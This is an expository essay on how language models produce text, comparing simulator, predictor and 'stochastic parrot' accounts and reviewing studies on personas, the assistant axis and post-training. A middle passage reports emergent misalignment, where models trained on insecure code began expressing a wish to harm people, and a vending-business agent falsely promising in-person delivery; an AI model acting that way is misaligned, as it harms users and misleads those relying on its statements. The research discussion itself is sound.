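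Other tests of chat-tuned models gave different results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance when asked which of them had written a text, and most rarely claimed any text as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who wrote it.

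The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at recognising machine text in general. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Both models are chat-tuned, and neither was tested on text it was still writing.

Naming the exact model is still hard. Fable 5.2 identified the right one for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake when it wrote about GPT-2. Both mistakes probably happened because a model's training text contains much more about its predecessors than about current models.

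## What the failures show about how the models work inside

GPT-3 may have started writing about GPT-2 because it inferred from its own repetitive text that the author was a machine. If so, a language model infers who is writing and continues in their manner, which is how many researchers think of these models. Others see a predictor that need not resemble the people whose text it predicts, or a program that combines words without understanding them. These views lead to different predictions about when the writing should break down, and none easily explains every known failure.

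### Simulated writers

The idea that a language model simulates writers is best known from janus's 2022 essay *Simulators*. A weather program can compute how a storm develops without being a storm. Janus similarly distinguishes the network, which contains the rules for how text continues, from the people and settings that appear when software samples from it. These characters can have beliefs and goals, but the network has none of its own, so it can write a miser's letter as readily as a philanthropist's.

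*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits the idea to several earlier works, including Andreas (2022) and Shanahan et al. (2023). The paper compares a language model to an author. In one example, Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

On this view, a text can go wrong because the model has inferred the wrong author, as in the essay about GPT-2 and the Victorian story with a cell phone. The view also explains why text-davinci-002's random numbers were much more evenly distributed when it imitated a Python interpreter, since a real interpreter would produce each number about equally often.

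A text can also go wrong because the model can't write the character well. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have had another purpose, such as sending a coded message. Only the coded message would count against their view. They attribute many of chatbots' odd mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the model's limits as an author.

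That is reasonable for any one mistake, but it makes the view hard to test, because one can attribute almost any failure either to the character or to the author's limits. The view is most useful where it makes a prediction. If a failure comes from an inference about the writer, new evidence about the writer should change the failure.

The breakdown after a long run of one word fits worst with the idea that the model simulates a writer. A model that had read "poem" a thousand times and inferred anything about the document should predict another "poem". Llama 1 instead wrote about the Industrial Revolution, though nothing in the text suggested a new writer. Attention sinks fully explain this, even if one calls it a limit of the simulator.

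### A task harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. To predict what follows 8,633, a model has to find its factors, and when the primes are large, this is much harder than multiplying them. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what happened in their experiment, but a model predicting that section has to predict what happened.

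Predicting mistakes and nonsense can also be harder than producing them. Anyone can make up a word, but guessing which word a particular person will make up takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without making as many errors herself. He concludes that the training task is different from being a human and harder, and that it would be surprising if a model trained on it thought as humans do.

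Some readers objected that this argument compares people with a perfect predictor, and no real model is close to perfect. A model might predict text well enough to match a typical person without solving the hardest cases. Defenders replied that the argument depends only on a weaker claim, that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Another objection is that the task doesn't determine what the network becomes, since simulating people might be a good way to predict what they write.

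A reply to *GPTs are predictors not imitators* suggests that people use "GPT" for two things and that "simulator" is the right word for one of them. One can distinguish the two by whether they include sampling. The network alone outputs probabilities and is a predictor, while the network and the sampling software together produce stories with characters. On this reading, janus and Yudkowsky disagree less than Yudkowsky's title implies.

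#### People at the models' own game

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested how well people do the models' task of predicting the next token. In an online game, 60 people read random web pages one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. Even GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, beat every player.

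Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may have lowered the players' scores, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A model's first guess says nothing about the rest of its probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, the players compared two candidates at a time, one of which was the true next token. If h(x) is the probability a person would give to token x, and y is the token that really came next, then

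h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "today", "all" and "heavily" are the only possible words after "It rained", and "today" is correct. If a player considers "all" 0.6 times as likely as "today" and "heavily" 0.4 times as likely, the ratios add up to 2, counting 1 for "today" itself. The player's probability for "today" is therefore 50%. The researchers drew the other candidate from the smallest GPT-2 and used a weighted sample of comparisons to estimate the full sum.

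People again did worse than fairly small models, such as the large version of GPT-2. The method tends to underestimate perplexity, which made the players look better than they were. But it also assumes that they answered to maximise their expected score, which the researchers admit is questionable, so the accuracy result is more reliable.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the models may have predicted web text better than people because they store more general knowledge. That knowledge is a fair advantage when measuring prediction, but it makes the comparison an unfair test of who understands a page better. On LAMBADA, where the last word depends on the whole passage, people did far better than any version of GPT-2.

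The game does show that a model can predict text well without writing well. Any of the players could probably have written a more coherent page than the GPT-Neo model that beat them. Training rewards a model for small improvements in predicting each token, and most of those improvements do little to make a story coherent. This is consistent with the contradictions in GPT-2's stories and with the way a model with a low log loss can still produce long samples that drift into nonsense.

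#### Where better prediction stopped helping

If predicting people differs from being like them, models should become less like people as they get better at prediction. Recent studies of reading support this. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can check how well a model's probabilities match the time people spend on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that better predictors used to match reading times more closely, but studies since about 2022 have found that more powerful models match them less closely.

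Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A model may predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where he was born. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. The mismatch between models and readers is especially clear for proper names and is stronger in larger models. The models also retain every word in the context window, including names that a reader of a long Russian novel would have forgotten.

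Models differ from people even when both are guessing. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) compared GPT-2, Pythia and another model with people asked to supply the next word of a sentence. Most of the models gave the people's answers far too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. The comparison isn't quite fair, since someone asked to complete a sentence may give its most typical ending, which is often not what an author would write.

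Of these observations, the earlier half of the reading results fits Yudkowsky's conclusion worst. For years, as models got better at predicting text, they also became more like human readers. The resemblance declined only when they started to predict words that readers could not. Researchers have also brought models closer to human reading times by training them on less text or by weakening their access to earlier words. So part of the difference comes specifically from excess knowledge and memory, and researchers can reduce it without changing the task.

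### Words without meaning

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of language based on how they combined in the training text, without reference to meaning. On this account, readers supply the meaning of a good paragraph themselves, and a failure is a passage where they can no longer do so, which reveals that the model's text never had meaning of its own.

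One would expect such a program to write about fires under water and an overfilled tank, as GPT-2 did, and to continue lists after the true answers have run out. But if "parrot" means repeating what others have written, the word describes even GPT-2 poorly, because most of its longer word sequences were new.

The seahorse emoji fits this account worst. If the model represents a seahorse emoji and only lacks a token for it, it has something that works like a meaning but lacks the form. Its mistakes, such as a horse or a tropical fish, are close in meaning to what it was asked for.

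There is also evidence that models plan ahead rather than merely adding one likely word after another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites related work in which a model's internal states contained information about its answer before it had written any reasoning.

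Choosing a rhyme for the end of one line takes only a short plan. A closed chat-tuned model may plan more than GPT-2 did. Planning doesn't prevent the failures, because a model can plan to write an emoji that doesn't exist, and the software can still sample a token that ruins a good plan.

The seahorse and the couplet are hard to reconcile with a form-without-meaning account in which the model produces text without any internal representation of its content. A defender of the account could reply that representations learned from text only record how words go together. If meaning requires a connection between words and things in the world, no study of a text-only model's internal states could find meaning in them. But this version of the account, unlike the first, doesn't predict which errors the model will make.

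### What an inhuman error shows

A pupil and a calculator can both multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, using entirely different methods. Similarly, Shah and colleagues point out that matching answers from a model and a person show that both solve the same problem, but not that they solve it in the same way. Even a single model, Pythia, used partly different attention heads to write the same loops after natural text and after ready-made copies.

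We can learn more from a model's errors than from its correct output, because two methods that agree on easy problems often make different mistakes. A pupil who adds by hand may forget to carry a digit, which a working calculator never does. But an error shows how a model writes good text only if the same parts of the network produce both. This is largely true of repetition loops, since the induction heads that sustain them also do useful copying in ordinary articles.

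Glitch tokens reveal much less about how the models work. Models read words without seeing their letters, which is certainly unlike human reading, but a useless vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is little evidence of what happens when the model reads "dog". The repeated-word breakdown is also fairly separate from normal writing, because a patch prevented it while barely changing the model's test scores.

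#### Tired people and human slips

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, including the slips. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the distinction to models and cites Dupre's argument that a model that learns to mimic performance may tell us little about competence.

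Several of the models' failures are slips rather than a lack of ability, because the same model does better under other conditions. A different sampling method can keep a model from repeating itself in a loop, and a differently worded question can stop it from explaining an invented term. The smallest GPT-2's poor score on LAMBADA, however, is more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

The slips have different causes, however. Oh and Linzen describe errors that people make because memory fades and similar items interfere with one another. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because "table" comes just before the verb. They also struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt". Language models make far fewer errors of the first kind, and their probabilities don't reflect readers' difficulty with the second. A model in a loop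 instead goes wrong because it copies earlier words too well.

When a long sample drifts into nonsense, the cause is the text the model has already written. The same model can still predict the end of an equally long human article well, so replacing its own text with human text removes the problem. This differs from fatigue, since a tired writer would not recover on being given someone else's draft.

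A bizarre breakdown in a model doesn't prove that it wrote its good paragraphs without understanding. Brain injury is a better comparison in this respect. Some people with brain injuries repeat a word or phrase involuntarily, and some people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently in sentences that make little sense, but we don't conclude from this that they spoke without understanding before the injury.

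The comparison with brain injury is a weak explanation, though. An injury changes the brain, whereas a looping model has the same parameters it had when it wrote a good page, and raising the temperature may end the loop. The closest equivalent to an injury is an experiment in which researchers interfere with part of the network, and in the repeated-word case, doing so fixed the fault.

### Chat tuning as the choice of a character

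Since a base model can write as many kinds of people, chat tuning might work by making it write as one of them. The blog post *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that developers specified this character very thinly, asking for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless and leaving the model to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI. *LLMs roleplay characters* similarly argues that the base model had to infer what kind of person is always cheerful and never says anything bad for the company's image, and that the result was a character with a customer service voice.

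This would help explain the stock answers and sameness of chat-tuned writing, since an assistant with few traits of its own has little reason to answer unusually. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replies that people also play characters, for example when they improvise on stage or change how they speak in different company. But people get hungry and tired whichever character they play, and their bodies and memories give them traits that a thinly described assistant lacks.

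Marks and colleagues turn the idea into what they call the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas and that post-training then selects and refines one, the Assistant. In its strongest form, the proposal treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If z is a possible character, x a request and y the response that training rewards, then

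p(z | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

A surprising result called emergent misalignment illustrates this prediction. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose a model starts with an 89% probability that the Assistant is competent and honest, 10% that it is careless and 1% that it is malicious. If these characters would insert a security hole without being asked 0.1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively, one such example raises the probability of a malicious Assistant from 1% to about 19%.

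When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, so the example is no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Training with such requests did prevent the broader change. The idea that models learn only the specific behaviour they practise would not explain why the wording of the request matters so much.

The Assistant also has habits that its developers probably did not train for. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on human characters from pretraining. Measurements of wording also fit this idea, since several replies from a chat-tuned model resemble replies from one person, and the tuned model's first choice of token is usually the same as the base model's.

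#### The assistant axis

The most direct evidence comes from the internal states of open models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat-tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and also as themselves. They averaged the models' internal states for each role and compared them. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The models' default state was 3% of the way from the consultants' end to the other.

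The researchers then defined an "assistant axis" by subtracting the average state for the roles from the average state for the default Assistant. Moving a model's states along this axis changed how it described itself. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen3 32B normally said Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its states away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

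Two findings suggest that the axis comes from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the answers that its chat-tuned version had given in each role, its internal states varied along nearly the same directions. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in a similar way when it reads them, but not that it would write them. Lu and colleagues also shifted the internal states of two base models along the axes of their chat-tuned versions while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose, which indicates that the direction already represented a kind of helpful person before chat tuning.

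Models can also drift away from the Assistant in long conversations. They stayed close to it when helping with code but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. To hold them in place, the researchers adjusted the internal state h whenever its position along the axis v fell below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has a length of 1, the position is 2 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis, raising the position to 5. With this limit, two models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to prompts that assigned them a dangerous role, and they did no worse on standard tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

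But character is only part of what happens inside the models. The directions that separate the roles accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in internal states across ordinary chatbot answers. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the answers, which a theory about personas doesn't explain.

### What tuning adds

Some evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Donoway and colleagues in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. But they also cite a study by Guo and colleagues, which found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Whether post-training can teach a new skill may depend on the skill, the size of the model and the amount of training.

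Tuning can also change how a model writes text that isn't the Assistant's. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that assigned the next task by a coin toss. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities.

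If tuning only selected a character, that character should not be able to influence the result of somebody else's coin flip. One explanation is that tuning gave the network itself a preference. A simpler one is that training against harmful content makes any text that leads towards it less likely, whoever is writing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, it always changed the subject. Under either explanation, tuning changed more than the Assistant's personality.

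The tests of whether Olmo 3 recognises its own text may support the same conclusion, since the effect appeared only after tuning and eventually occurred outside the assistant's turn as well.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also made a mistake that is hard to attribute to any plausible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No", and then apologised and said the sum was correct. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was combining incompatible traits, skill at arithmetic and a tendency to answer "No" to apparent trick questions. The mistake could equally come from a post-training habit that overrides the character.

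The difference between selecting and building is also less sharp than it sounds. Ideal reward training only selects, in the sense that it reweights the base model's responses and can never produce one that the base model gave zero probability. But when β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, is 0.05, a reward advantage of 1.04 can raise a response's probability from one in a billion to about 50%. A user would almost certainly never have seen that response from the base model, and would reasonably call it new.

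Behaviour outside the training examples is therefore more informative than whether the base model could have given the same answer. If tuning selects a character, narrow training should also change unrelated behaviour in ways that fit a recognisable kind of person. Emergent misalignment is a clear case. If tuning builds a separate skill or habit, the change should follow the training task even where no recognisable kind of person would behave that way. The chess puzzles and the coin toss suggest that this happens too.

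Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their model explains. They expect that much heavier post-training could make chatbots less like characters from the training text, but say they did not notice this in 2025, when developers increased post-training substantially. In the title of a 2026 post listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, nostalgebraist calls assistant personas "increasingly incoherent", based on subjective observations. If that impression is right, the Assistant's character will become a less reliable guide to what a chatbot does.
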